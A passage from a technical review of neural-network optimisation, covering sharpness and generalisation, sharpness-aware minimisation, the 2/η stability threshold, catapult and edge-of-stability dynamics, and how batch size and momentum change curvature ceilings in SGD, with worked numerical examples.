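The third part concerns stability. In the memorising network, each example affects only its own unit, so every nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian equals ℓ = [r² + (d + 1)/r²]/n. If the weights move slightly away from the solution along one of the corresponding eigenvectors, each gradient-descent update multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηℓ. Harwani approximates SAM by replacing ℓ with ℓ(1 + γℓ), where γ increases with ρ.

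Suppose r = 0.2, η = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, with d and n as before. Then ℓ = 7.75. Each gradient descent step multiplies the displacement by −0.55, so the displacement shrinks and the network keeps memorising. Each SAM step multiplies it by −1.15, so the displacement grows and the weights leave the memorising solution. At r = 1, ℓ is only 0.32, and the memorising solution is stable under both methods. SAM therefore helps only after weight decay has made r small, which fits the experiments.

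The theorem does not show where the weights go next. At the same r, the generalising network is even less stable, because its curvature is concentrated in fewer directions. With r = 0.2 and equal numbers of examples for each of its four units, its λmax is at least 18.8, above the gradient-descent limit of 2/η = 10. It is much flatter at about r = 0.76, where its weights are smallest, so the weights would also have to change scale. Harwani acknowledges that the stability thresholds may differ for transformers, cross-entropy loss and mini-batch training.

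### Sharper networks with higher accuracy

Keskar and colleagues had already found that data augmentation could close the large-batch gap while leaving the solutions sharp. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams tested augmentation, weight decay and SAM under closer control. For every method, they trained each network from the same ten sets of random starting weights and data orders. The table shows their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

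| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness κ | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 | 0.07 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

Higher values of both measures mean a sharper solution, so the least accurate network was also the flattest. Even SAM, which is meant to flatten solutions, made them sharper by these measures. Foret and colleagues found that SAM lowered the Hessian eigenvalues, but they used a different network and measure.

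Sharpness did not always rise with accuracy. On TinyImageNet, SAM raised the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered its Fisher–Rao norm. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams varied ρ on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was highest at ρ = 0.25, where it reached 83.5% and κ was 4,876. At ρ = 0.5, κ remained high at 4,156 but accuracy fell to 62.9%. At ρ = 0.0025, the network was flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline.

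The networks in these comparisons differ in how well they fit the training data as well as in sharpness. The baseline classified every training image correctly, while the network with augmentation and SAM classified about 98% correctly. Both measures in the table tend to shrink as a network's predictions on the training data become more confident, so a baseline that fits the training set almost perfectly will look flat. This problem is smaller when SAM is the only change, because both networks then reach 100% training accuracy, although their losses may still differ.

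Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the inner ring closer to the outer one. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap between the rings narrowed. A solution can therefore be sharp because the task needs a precise boundary. They conclude that sharpness does not always indicate poor generalisation and that its causal role remains unresolved.

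### Replies open to defenders of flatness

One objection to these studies is that they measured the wrong kind of sharpness. This is a fair criticism of Kaur and colleagues, because λmax covers only one direction, but it is weaker against the other studies. Harwani's memorising networks were flat by both λmax and relative flatness, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found networks that were both more accurate and sharper, using two measures that are robust to many rescalings. Another measure may do better, but it would have to predict the results of new interventions.

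Sharpness may matter when it is measured on small groups of examples. Foret and colleagues split each batch into groups of m examples and, for each group, took a separate step in the weights to raise the loss. Networks trained with smaller groups tended to generalise better, and sharpness measured on smaller groups better predicted the gap between training and test error.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction on half the images, and a curvature of 100 in a perpendicular direction on the other half. The average loss has a curvature of only 50 in each direction, so a step of 0.1 raises it by at most 0.25. If the worst step is chosen separately for each half, the average rise is 0.5. Using a single uphill step for a large batch can therefore miss sharpness that separate steps for small groups would detect.

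This might explain why SAM failed with batches of 5,000 in Kaur and colleagues' networks without batch normalisation. Foret and colleagues used batches of 4,096 on ImageNet, but divided them among processors that each computed their own uphill step. The explanation is plausible, but Kaur and colleagues do not report computing the uphill step on smaller groups at the large batch size, so it is untested on their networks.

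SAM may also improve accuracy for reasons other than flatness. Kaur and colleagues point out that its single uphill step approximately penalises ρ times the length of the gradient, rather than λmax. If the gradients on two halves of a batch cancel, this penalty is zero when SAM uses the whole batch, but not when it treats the halves separately. Geiping and colleagues similarly improved full-batch training by penalising the gradients of small groups of examples, so smaller gradients could explain why SAM works better with small groups.

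SAM's accuracy gains might come from smaller gradients rather than lower sharpness, which weakens the best evidence that sharpness plays a causal role. Sharpness could still play one, because gradient size and curvature are often linked. Uneven label noise breaks this link in Xu and colleagues' linear networks, so training such networks with SAM could help show which of the two matters for accuracy.

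## Stability theory and full-batch measurements

Experiments that change sharpness have not settled whether it affects test accuracy. Its link with training instability is easier to test, and the cleanest tests use full-batch training, which has no sampling noise.

### Why the threshold is 2/η

The loss ½λx² has slope λx, so each update moves x to x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is above 1/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is negative and x jumps to the other side of the minimum each time. If λ is above 2/η, the factor is below −1 and each jump lands further from the minimum than the last.

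With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. The factor is −0.5 for λ = 150 and −1.1 for λ = 210.

| Update | x, λ = 150 | Loss, λ = 150 | x, λ = 210 | Loss, λ = 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.121 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.0125 | 0.012 | −0.133 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.00625 | 0.003 | 0.146 | 2.25 |

After 50 updates at λ = 210, x is about 11.7 and the loss is above 14,000.

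On a quadratic loss with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian can be treated as a separate one-weight problem. Cohen and colleagues give an example with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the factors 1 − ηλ are −0.8 and 0.91, so the run converges. At η = 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the run diverges along the first direction while still converging along the second. λmax is the right measure here because a single direction above the threshold is enough to make the run diverge.

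With momentum coefficient β, the threshold becomes (2 + 2β)/η for ordinary (Polyak) momentum and (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for Nesterov momentum. At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these are 380 and about 136.

### Two copies of one function

Rescaling a network changes which learning rates are stable, even though its outputs stay the same. For example, the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has equivalent minima at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1. Suppose gradient descent starts near each minimum with ab = 1.01 and a learning rate of 0.1. Near the first, each update multiplies the error, ab − 1, by about 0.8, giving 0.01, 0.008 and 0.0064. Near the second, each update multiplies it by about −9, giving 0.01, −0.09, 0.81 and −7.3. This run diverges because the learning rate is far above the sharper minimum's stability limit of 0.02. Adaptive sharpness is the same at both minima, so it does not distinguish their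 stability.

### The catapult

The quadratic calculation implies that training above the threshold must diverge, but neural networks often recover. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained how with a model simple enough to solve. In its smallest version, the output is f = uv, the product of two weights, the target is 0 and the loss is ½f². With λ = u² + v², one update of gradient descent gives exactly

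f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²) f

λ ← λ + ηf²(ηλ − 4)

While f is small, λ hardly changes and f follows the quadratic rule. Once f is large, λ falls according to the second equation, provided ηλ is below 4. The table starts from u = 10 and v = 0.1 with η = 0.03, so λ starts well above the threshold of 66.7.

| Update | Output f | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 99.9 |
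| 4 | 15.2 | 116 | 97.5 |
| 5 | −26.1 | 341 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 28.4 | 402 | 63.4 |
| 7 | −5.0 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 10 | −1.7 | 1.4 | 8.3 |

The loss rises 800-fold before λ drops below the threshold, and then the run converges to a minimum where λ is about 7.5. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the *catapult*. In their model, the curvature stays roughly constant if the learning rate is below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature. The run catapults to a flatter region if the learning rate is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, and diverges if it is above 4/λ₀.

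Lewkowycz and colleagues trained wide networks with squared-error loss, including a fully connected network on MNIST and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They measured curvature by the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares the output gradients of pairs of training examples. Where the squared error is zero, this eigenvalue equals λmax. They found the predicted change at a learning rate of 2/λ₀, and in the catapult range the loss rose for fewer than ten updates before falling. For ReLU networks, the largest usable learning rate was about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀. Crossing 2/η therefore predicts a jump in the loss, but an engineer who took it as the point of divergence would rule out usable learning rates of up to about six times 2/λ₀.

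The catapult range also gave the best test accuracy when every run had the same number of updates. That comparison favours high learning rates, because runs at low ones barely move from their starting weights. When Lewkowycz and colleagues instead gave each run the same total of learning rate times updates, the Wide ResNet still did best at learning rates above 2/λ₀. A smaller convolutional network did equally well at every learning rate up to the maximum, and its accuracy was not correlated with curvature.

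### Progressive sharpening

A network that starts below the threshold seldom stays below it, because λmax usually rises during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using squared-error loss. They chose a learning rate of 2/600 so that λmax would never reach the threshold of 600. λmax dipped briefly and then climbed until training accuracy reached 99%, a rise they call *progressive sharpening*.

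λmax rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when they trained VGG-19, a deep convolutional network with batch normalisation, on all of CIFAR-10 using an approximation of *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Keeping λmax below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is only 12.5, the network finished training in 329 updates.

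Sharpness rises less during training when networks are shallow or wide, or when tasks are easy. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that it rises more with larger training sets, deeper networks and larger batches.

Nobody has a general explanation for progressive sharpening. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that in one small model, for suitable learning rates and starting weights, λmax rises at every update until it exceeds 2/η. It rises because some examples move closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss curves most. This cannot explain every case, because Cohen and colleagues also saw sharpening with squared-error loss, which has the same curvature at every output.

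### The edge of stability

When Cohen and colleagues trained the same small network at η = 0.01, λmax reached the threshold of 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. About 215 updates later, the swings had grown large enough to make the loss spike. The loss then started falling again, with frequent small rises, while λmax stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, a regime called the *edge of stability*.

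Their main plots show the training loss and λmax for several learning rates, with a dashed line at 2/η for each rate. Each λmax curve rises to its line and flattens there. The curves for different learning rates coincide when plotted against learning rate times number of updates, until each one reaches its threshold, so up to that point the runs follow the same path at different speeds.

They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with five activation functions, trained with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss. It also appeared in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, in deep linear networks, and in ResNet and VGG networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With momentum, λmax levelled off at the momentum thresholds instead. However, some ReLU networks became unstable slightly below 2/η, and λmax usually fell at the end of cross-entropy training.

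Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at update 6,000. λmax immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new edge, at 300. The cut changed neither the weights nor the data, so the higher learning rate had been holding λmax down.

This behaviour undermines a traditional rule of setting the learning rate to 1/λmax and adjusting it as λmax changes. When Cohen and colleagues tried the rule, the loss fell at every update, but progressive sharpening kept pushing the learning rate down. A constant rate of 1/λ₀ did much better, even though the loss often went up.

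### How oscillation lowers curvature

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training at the edge does not diverge. The quadratic approximation treats curvature as constant, so it cannot describe a run that changes its own curvature. They kept the next term in the expansion of the loss, the cubic one. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x from a point w along u, the direction of the top eigenvalue. The gradient is then approximately

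∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xλmax·u + ½x²∇λmax(w)

The first term is the ordinary gradient at w. The second produces the oscillation and changes sign with x, so it largely cancels between successive updates. The third comes from the cubic term and points in the direction in which λmax increases fastest. Because an update moves against the gradient, the third term pushes the weights towards lower curvature. This happens because the loss at a fixed distance from the valley floor is lower where the valley is wider, so moving downhill from the wall also means moving towards a wider part. The push depends on x², so it is the same on both sides of the valley.

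For a numerical example, let η = 0.01, let progressive sharpening raise λmax by 1 per update, and let the squared length of ∇λmax be 20,000. The third term then lowers λmax by 100x² per update, which produces a cycle:

1. While x is tiny, λmax rises by 1 per update and passes 200.
2. Above 200 the swings grow. At λmax = 210, each is 10% larger than the last.
3. Once x exceeds 0.1, the downward push is stronger than the sharpening. At x = 0.2, λmax falls by 3 per update.
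4. When λmax is below 200, the swings shrink, the push fades and sharpening takes over again.

Damian and colleagues call this *self-stabilisation*. They proved that gradient descent at the edge stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping λmax at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes, among other things, that progressive sharpening continues and that only one eigenvalue has reached the threshold. They also checked their predictions of the loss and λmax against real networks.

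Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports the mechanism. Jastrzębski and co-workers modified SGD to remove all movement along the sharpest direction, and λmax then rose further than usual. This suggests that the oscillation helps limit curvature rather than merely accompanying the limit.

### Averaging out the oscillation

In longer runs, several eigenvalues usually reach the threshold, and the oscillations along their eigenvectors interact chaotically. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) model the average path of the weights instead of the individual oscillations. They describe this path with a smooth curve, the *central flow*, which is gradient flow plus a penalty on curvature just strong enough to stop any eigenvalue from rising past 2/η.

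When one eigenvalue is at the edge, this condition determines the average squared size of the swings. In the example above, the push and the sharpening balance when it is 0.01. The swings then add ½ × 200 × 0.01 = 1 to the average training loss. The loss on the central flow never rises, so the jagged loss curve is a falling curve plus the contribution from the swings.

In a test on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached 200 at about update 2,900 and the second at about update 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout and predicted the size of the swings in each direction, while gradient flow drifted away. The derivation is informal, and the predictions get worse at very high learning rates and after large loss spikes, which are more common with cross-entropy loss.

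The central flow separates two effects of the learning rate. A higher rate moves the weights along their path faster, and it lowers the ceiling on λmax, which changes the path.

### Two-step cycles and the pull towards 2/η

Self-stabilisation explains what happens once a run is near the threshold. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why runs from very different starting points end up there. If d is the change in the weights at one update and r is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, the loss changes by exactly

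−(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr)

Summing over a whole run shows that the average of r, weighted by each update's squared length, is 2/η − 2F/S, where F is the total fall in loss and S is the sum of the squared lengths. If η = 0.01 and F = 2, the average is 100 when S = 0.04 and 196 when S = 1. Because the loss can fall only so far, a run that keeps taking sizeable steps must have an average curvature close to 2/η.

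The identity does not assume progressive sharpening, but it does not explain it either. If a run settles quickly into a flat minimum, the sum of its squared step lengths is small, and its average curvature can stay far below the threshold. The identity also concerns curvature along the steps, which need not equal λmax. In Litman's experiment with a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.5, both quantities levelled off near 4.

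Other recent work uses bifurcation theory, the study of how a system's behaviour changes when a setting crosses a critical value. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a loss with one weight and two valleys, which can be written as ¼(x² − 1)². The minimum at x = 1 has a curvature of 2, so it becomes unstable when the learning rate η exceeds 1. At η = 1.1 the weight does not diverge but settles into alternating between 0.815 and 1.116, where the curvature is 0.99 and 2.74, on either side of 2/η = 1.82. At higher learning rates this cycle also becomes unstable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) finds that in deep linear networks the period of the oscillation doubles repeatedly until the motion is chaotic.

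A weight caught in such a cycle never reaches the minimum. In large networks, minima form connected valleys instead of isolated points, so the weights can also move along the valley. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proves that if the loss has the right shape across the valley, the weights oscillate stably from side to side while drifting along it towards lower curvature. Under the same condition, a run that starts close enough to a minimum whose λmax is exactly 2/η converges to a point in the valley. The classical guarantee does not cover this case. The shape condition involves third and fourth derivatives of the loss. Gan cites early evidence that fully connected networks satisfy it but says that no theory explains why they should.

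### What the final top eigenvalue measures

At a constant learning rate η, full-batch training of a deep network tends to end with λmax close to 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a five-layer ReLU network from the same starting weights at several learning rates, and the final λmax was close to 2/η each time. The same happened in a model that multiplies four weights together, which ended with a λmax of about 8, 10 and 12 at learning rates of 2/8, 2/10 and 2/12. They also proved that, for small learning rates, many starting points lead to minima with λmax just below 2/η.

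For networks trained to the edge of stability, λmax reflects the step size as much as the solution. Two networks trained to the edge at η = 0.01 will both have a λmax near 2/η = 200, even if one is much more accurate on new data. In a study that varies the learning rate, λmax is therefore little more than a proxy for that rate. Cutting the learning rate late in training complicates the comparison further, because λmax then starts to rise towards a new threshold and its final value depends on how long training continues.

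The learning rate can also affect what a network learns. In their tutorial *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) fitted a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units to 30 noisy data points. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.5 produced a simpler function, with fewer straight pieces. This effect could explain a link between low λmax and good generalisation.

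λmax does carry information about the solution when a run never reaches the edge, or catapults well below it. In the catapult example, the final curvature was 7.5 although the threshold was 66.7. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar gap in a two-layer linear network whose layers started at very different scales. As an indicator of instability, λmax is most useful early in training, when comparing it with 2/η shows whether the loss is about to jump. Later on, a λmax at the threshold is the normal state of a full-batch run that is making progress.

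## Measurements under mini-batch training

In full-batch training, λmax tends to level off at 2/η. With mini-batches it levels off lower, and smaller batches lower it further. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. λmax settled at about 202 with full-batch training and at about 131 with batches of 50.

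Keskar and colleagues had seen the same pattern in trained networks, where small batches gave flatter solutions. The threshold 2/η does not depend on batch size, so it cannot explain this pattern. Cohen and colleagues limited their claim to full-batch training and left open what stability means when each update uses a different batch.

### Curvature that differs between examples

The curvature of a single training example's loss can differ from the curvature of the average loss. Wu, Ma and E (2018) showed in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* that this variation can make SGD unstable at a minimum where full-batch gradient descent is stable.

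Wu and colleagues give an example with one weight x, two training examples and two minima, at x = 0 and x = 1. The average curvature is 2 at both. At x = 0 both examples have a curvature of 2, but at x = 1 one has 0.2 and the other 3.8. With η = 0.7 the full-batch threshold is 2.86, so full-batch descent is stable at both minima, and each update multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.4. SGD with a batch of one example behaves the same way at x = 0. But at x = 1 each update multiplies the displacement by either 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which example it draws. The squares of these factors average 1.75, so the displacement grows. When they started SGD 0.00001 away from x = 1, it ended at x = 0.

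With one weight, n examples and batches of B, a minimum is stable if

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²(n − B)/(B(n − 1)) ≤ 1

Here a is the average curvature and s is the standard deviation of the curvature between examples, called the *non-uniformity*. The second term is zero for full-batch training and grows as the batch shrinks. In a network, a becomes λmax and s is computed from the Hessians of the individual examples. Stability then requires λmax ≤ 2/η and, when B is much smaller than n, approximately s ≤ √B/η.

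Only the second limit depends on the batch size, so the theory directly implies that small batches need low non-uniformity, but not that they need low λmax. However, Wu and colleagues found that non-uniformity was roughly proportional to λmax in trained networks. In their full-batch solutions, s was about twice λmax. If that ratio always held, the one-weight condition would limit the curvature to 2/(η(1 + 4/B)). At η = 0.01, this is 40 for a batch of 1, 100 for a batch of 4 and 192 for a batch of 100. Proportionality could explain why small batches lead to low λmax, but nobody had derived the proportionality from theory.

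They also tested whether the limits predict when SGD leaves a minimum. Full-batch training on 1,000 FashionMNIST images at η = 0.1 ended at a minimum with a non-uniformity of 45. The limit for SGD at the same learning rate is 10 for a batch of 1 and 20 for a batch of 4. When they switched to SGD with either batch size, the weights left the minimum within a few updates and settled in a flatter one. With 200 randomly labelled images added to the data, the minimum had a non-uniformity of 52. SGD with a batch of 4 left that minimum, while SGD with a batch of 100, for which the limit is 100, stayed.

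In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the weights left the minimum because each update amplified a tiny displacement, not because gradient noise pushed them out, as Keskar and colleagues had proposed for sharp basins. The networks fitted the training data almost exactly, so the gradient for each example was close to zero at the minimum and there was very little noise.

### The break-even point

Wu and colleagues used the condition to study where SGD can finish. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to the early part of training. In their model, λmax rises until the left side of the condition first reaches 1, at what they call the *break-even point*. It stops rising there because any further increase would make the steepest direction unstable. With a larger learning rate or a smaller batch, training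 reaches the break-even point at a lower λmax.

Jastrzębski and colleagues' measurements agreed with this. On CIFAR-10, the highest λmax that a simple convolutional network reached during training was 211 at η = 0.01 and 26 at η = 0.1. Smaller batches also gave lower peaks, both for this network and for a ResNet-32. The peaks came early, at around 60% training accuracy. The peaks of 211 and 26 are above the full-batch thresholds of 200 and 20, possibly because they estimated λmax on about 5% of the training images, and λmax tends to be higher for the average loss over a small sample than for the loss over the full set.

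Small batches also led to regions of the loss landscape where the gradient varied less between batches. The total variance of the gradient peaked at 5.6 in a run with batches of 10 and at 10.9 in a run with batches of 100, both measured with batches of 128. The break-even model thus correctly predicts the direction of each effect, but not the value at which a measure of curvature should stop rising.

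### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano found such a measure in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*. For a random batch, let g be the gradient of that batch's loss and H the Hessian of that batch's loss. *Batch sharpness* is

(average of gᵀHg) / (average of ‖g‖²)

where both averages run over random batches. For a single batch, gᵀHg/‖g‖² is the curvature of the batch's loss in the direction in which SGD is about to move. Averaging the top and bottom separately gives more weight to batches with large gradients, which move the weights further.

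The threshold follows from the effect of one update. Moving the weights by −ηg changes the batch's own loss by about

−η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg

To second order, the average change in a batch's loss after an update computed on that batch is zero when batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that value, updates overshoot and, on average, raise the loss on the batch.

In the two-example case, the gradients near x = 1 are proportional to the curvatures 0.2 and 3.8. Batch sharpness for single examples is therefore (0.2³ + 3.8³)/(0.2² + 3.8²) = 3.79, above the threshold of 2.86 even though λmax is 2. Andreyev and Beneventano proved more generally that, for locally quadratic losses, the average squared length of the batch gradient grows exponentially if λmax is below 2/η but batch sharpness is slightly above 2/η.

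The experiments used a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14, trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. Some runs were repeated on 32,000 images and on SVHN. Batch sharpness rose during training, reached 2/η and stayed there at every learning rate and batch size tested. λmax stopped rising at the same time, but at a lower level, and then stayed level or fell. Above a certain batch size, which depended on the learning rate, λmax approached its full-batch value.

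### Telling two kinds of oscillation apart

SGD with a constant learning rate oscillates even where the curvature is too low to make it diverge. Suppose that each example i has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)², where the aᵢ have a standard deviation of 1. Every batch then has a curvature of 1. With one example per batch and η = 0.1, x fluctuates around the minimum with a standard deviation of 0.23. Raising η to 0.2 increases this to 0.33, but the fluctuations don't keep growing. The run diverges only if η exceeds 2.

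Some measures reach 2/η even in this harmless case, where the curvature is only 1. One such measure averages gᵀHg using the full-batch Hessian and divides by the average squared length of the full-batch gradient. Its value here is 20, which is exactly 2/η, while batch sharpness is 1. A measure that hovers at 2/η therefore does not by itself show that curvature limits training.

Andreyev and Beneventano call this kind of oscillation noise-driven. In the curvature-driven kind, updates overshoot because the batches' curvature is too high for the learning rate. To tell the two apart, they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size in the middle of a run. This change makes noise-driven oscillation somewhat larger before it settles again, but it causes a catapult to a flatter region if the oscillation is curvature-driven.

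Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size caused catapults only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Batch sharpness then settled at the new threshold. Lowering the learning rate or increasing the batch size instead restarted progressive sharpening. λmax would not have predicted these results, because it was below both the old and new values of 2/η when the learning rate was raised, and changing the batch size does not alter the full-batch loss.

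λmax also depended on the history of the run. After a cut in the learning rate, λmax rose again but ended lower than in a run that had used the smaller rate from the start. Batch sharpness fell briefly after such a cut before it rose, which Andreyev and Beneventano could not explain.

### The gap between λmax and the threshold

Andreyev and Beneventano left open how far below 2/η λmax should settle. Liao and colleagues answer this by adding gradient noise to the self-stabilisation mechanism, in which oscillation along the steepest direction pushes the weights towards lower curvature. Their formula for the gap is

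ΔS = ηβσ²/(4α)

- ΔS is the distance between 2/η and the level at which λmax settles.
- α measures progressive sharpening. It is minus the dot product of the gradient of the loss and the gradient of λmax, so ηα is the rise in λmax per update.
- β is the squared length of the gradient of λmax, without its component along the steepest direction. It sets the strength of the push towards lower curvature and is unrelated to the momentum coefficient.
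- σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction, which is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the batch size.

In the earlier example of self-stabilisation, η = 0.01, β = 20,000 and λmax rises by 1 per update, so α = 100. The squared swing has to average 0.01, and without noise the swings keep this size only if λmax averages 200. With σ² = 20, noise adds η²σ² = 0.002 to the squared swing at every update, so the rest of the update has to shrink it from 0.01 to 0.008, which requires a λmax of about 190. Halving the batch doubles σ², and λmax settles at about 180.

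Liao and colleagues checked this on a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. λmax settled at 190.8 with batches of 50, at 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and at 207.8 with full-batch training. The gap below the full-batch level scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27, against a predicted −1. They could not test the predicted size of the gap, because the formula needs a positive α and their measured values were often negative. Their results therefore support only the dependence on batch size, and even that conflicts with Andreyev and Beneventano, who found no consistent power law. Andreyev and Beneventano measured the gap from 2/η instead of from the full-batch level, which may explain some of the disagreement.

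The theory also predicts that batch sharpness reaches 2/η while λmax stays lower. Liao and colleagues report that batch sharpness clustered near 200 at batch sizes of 100, 500 and 2,000. At 2,000, both measures were close to the full-batch value. At 100, however, batch sharpness was about 183 and λmax about 200, so it was λmax that was at the threshold. This may be partly because Liao and colleagues computed the curvature for each batch and then took a plain average. In the two-example case, this method gives 2 instead of 3.79 and misses the instability.

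Another difficulty is that the formula accounts only for gradient noise. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. λmax settled well below 2/η, as it does for SGD, when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, but not when they added Gaussian noise to the gradient. This suggests that variation in curvature between batches also matters, as in Wu and colleagues' condition. The result does not refute the formula, because the Gaussian noise may have been too weak along the steepest direction to produce a visible gap between λmax and 2/η.

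### Momentum

In full-batch training, momentum raises the stability threshold to 2(1 + β)/η, where β is now the momentum coefficient. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that momentum lowers the threshold when batches are small, with batch sharpness levelling off at 2(1 − β)/η.

| Setting, with η = 0.01 | Level of batch sharpness |
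|---|---|
| No momentum, any batch size | 200 |
| β = 0.9, small batches | 20 |
| β = 0.9, large batches | 380 |

With large batches, the gradient along the steepest direction changes sign at every update. Successive gradients partly cancel in momentum's running sum, which reduces the effective learning rate from η to η/(1 + β). With small batches, random differences between batches drive the instability, and this cancellation does not reduce their effect. Each gradient keeps contributing to later updates and in total moves the weights by η/(1 − β) times its length, which is ten times as far as without momentum when β = 0.9.

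For a single weight, Andreyev and colleagues derived the largest stable learning rate at any batch size:

1/η = a/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a(1 − β))

Here a is the average curvature and s² is the variance of the curvature between batches. At x = 1 in the two-example case, a is 2, and s² is 3.24 when each batch is a single example. Adding momentum of 0.9 then lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.55 to 0.12. In full-batch training s² is 0, and the same momentum raises the largest stable learning rate from 1 to 1.9.

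In the experiments on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, "small" meant batches of up to 16. A broad range of larger batch sizes, including those used in much of practical CIFAR-10 training, gave intermediate levels. Nesterov momentum gave the same small-batch level, but its large-batch level was its lower full-batch threshold, about 136 in the table's setting.

Andreyev and colleagues also repeated the mid-run test with momentum. For batches of 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, the small-batch level is 50. Raising β to 0.95, which lowers the level to 25, caused a catapult. Raising η to 0.0067 or reducing the batch size also caused one. Reducing the batch size leaves the level unchanged but raises batch sharpness. They have no proof that batch sharpness determines stability with momentum, so they treat it as an indicator.

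These ceilings matter only if training reaches them. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. They used ten optimisers, some without momentum and others with different forms of it, and compared runs by effective learning rate, which is η/(1 − β) for ordinary momentum. At low and medium rates, the final λmax was nearly the same for every optimiser and depended on the network. At low rates, it ended below its starting value. Each optimiser had its own ceiling only at high rates, where the ceiling fell in proportion to 1/η. A stability threshold therefore cannot explain differences in sharpness between runs with small learning rates.

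### A link to batch size without a link to test error

Whether an update overshoots depends on the learning rate, the momentum and the curvature of the training batches, none of which involves unseen data. Suppose two runs with η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 reach the same test accuracy, one with small batches and the other with large ones. If both reach their ceilings, batch sharpness will be about 20 in the small-batch run and 380 in the large-batch run. The large-batch solution would be much sharper, although sharpness had no effect on accuracy. If small batches also improved accuracy for a separate reason, sharpness and test error would rise together.

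Flatter solutions could still be better, and Wu and colleagues' experiment gives some sign of this. On the data with random labels, test accuracy was 71.4% at the original minimum. It rose to 72.4% after SGD with a batch size of 4 moved to a flatter one, and to 72.7% when they instead used full-batch descent with a higher learning rate. On the clean data, the gains were below one percentage point. However, the moves changed much else besides sharpness, and Wu and colleagues also constructed an example in which the flatter solution has worse test accuracy. Andreyev and Beneventano leave open whether training at the threshold helps or harms performance.

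It is also uncertain how much of Keskar and colleagues' original result this mechanism explains. They used Adam and cross-entropy loss, while the batch-sharpness experiments used SGD, with or without momentum, and squared error. When Liao and colleagues switched their convolutional network to cross-entropy loss, λmax peaked at around 95, less than half the threshold, and then fell to about 15 at every batch size, including the full batch.

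## Experiments on divergence, warmup and batch-size scaling

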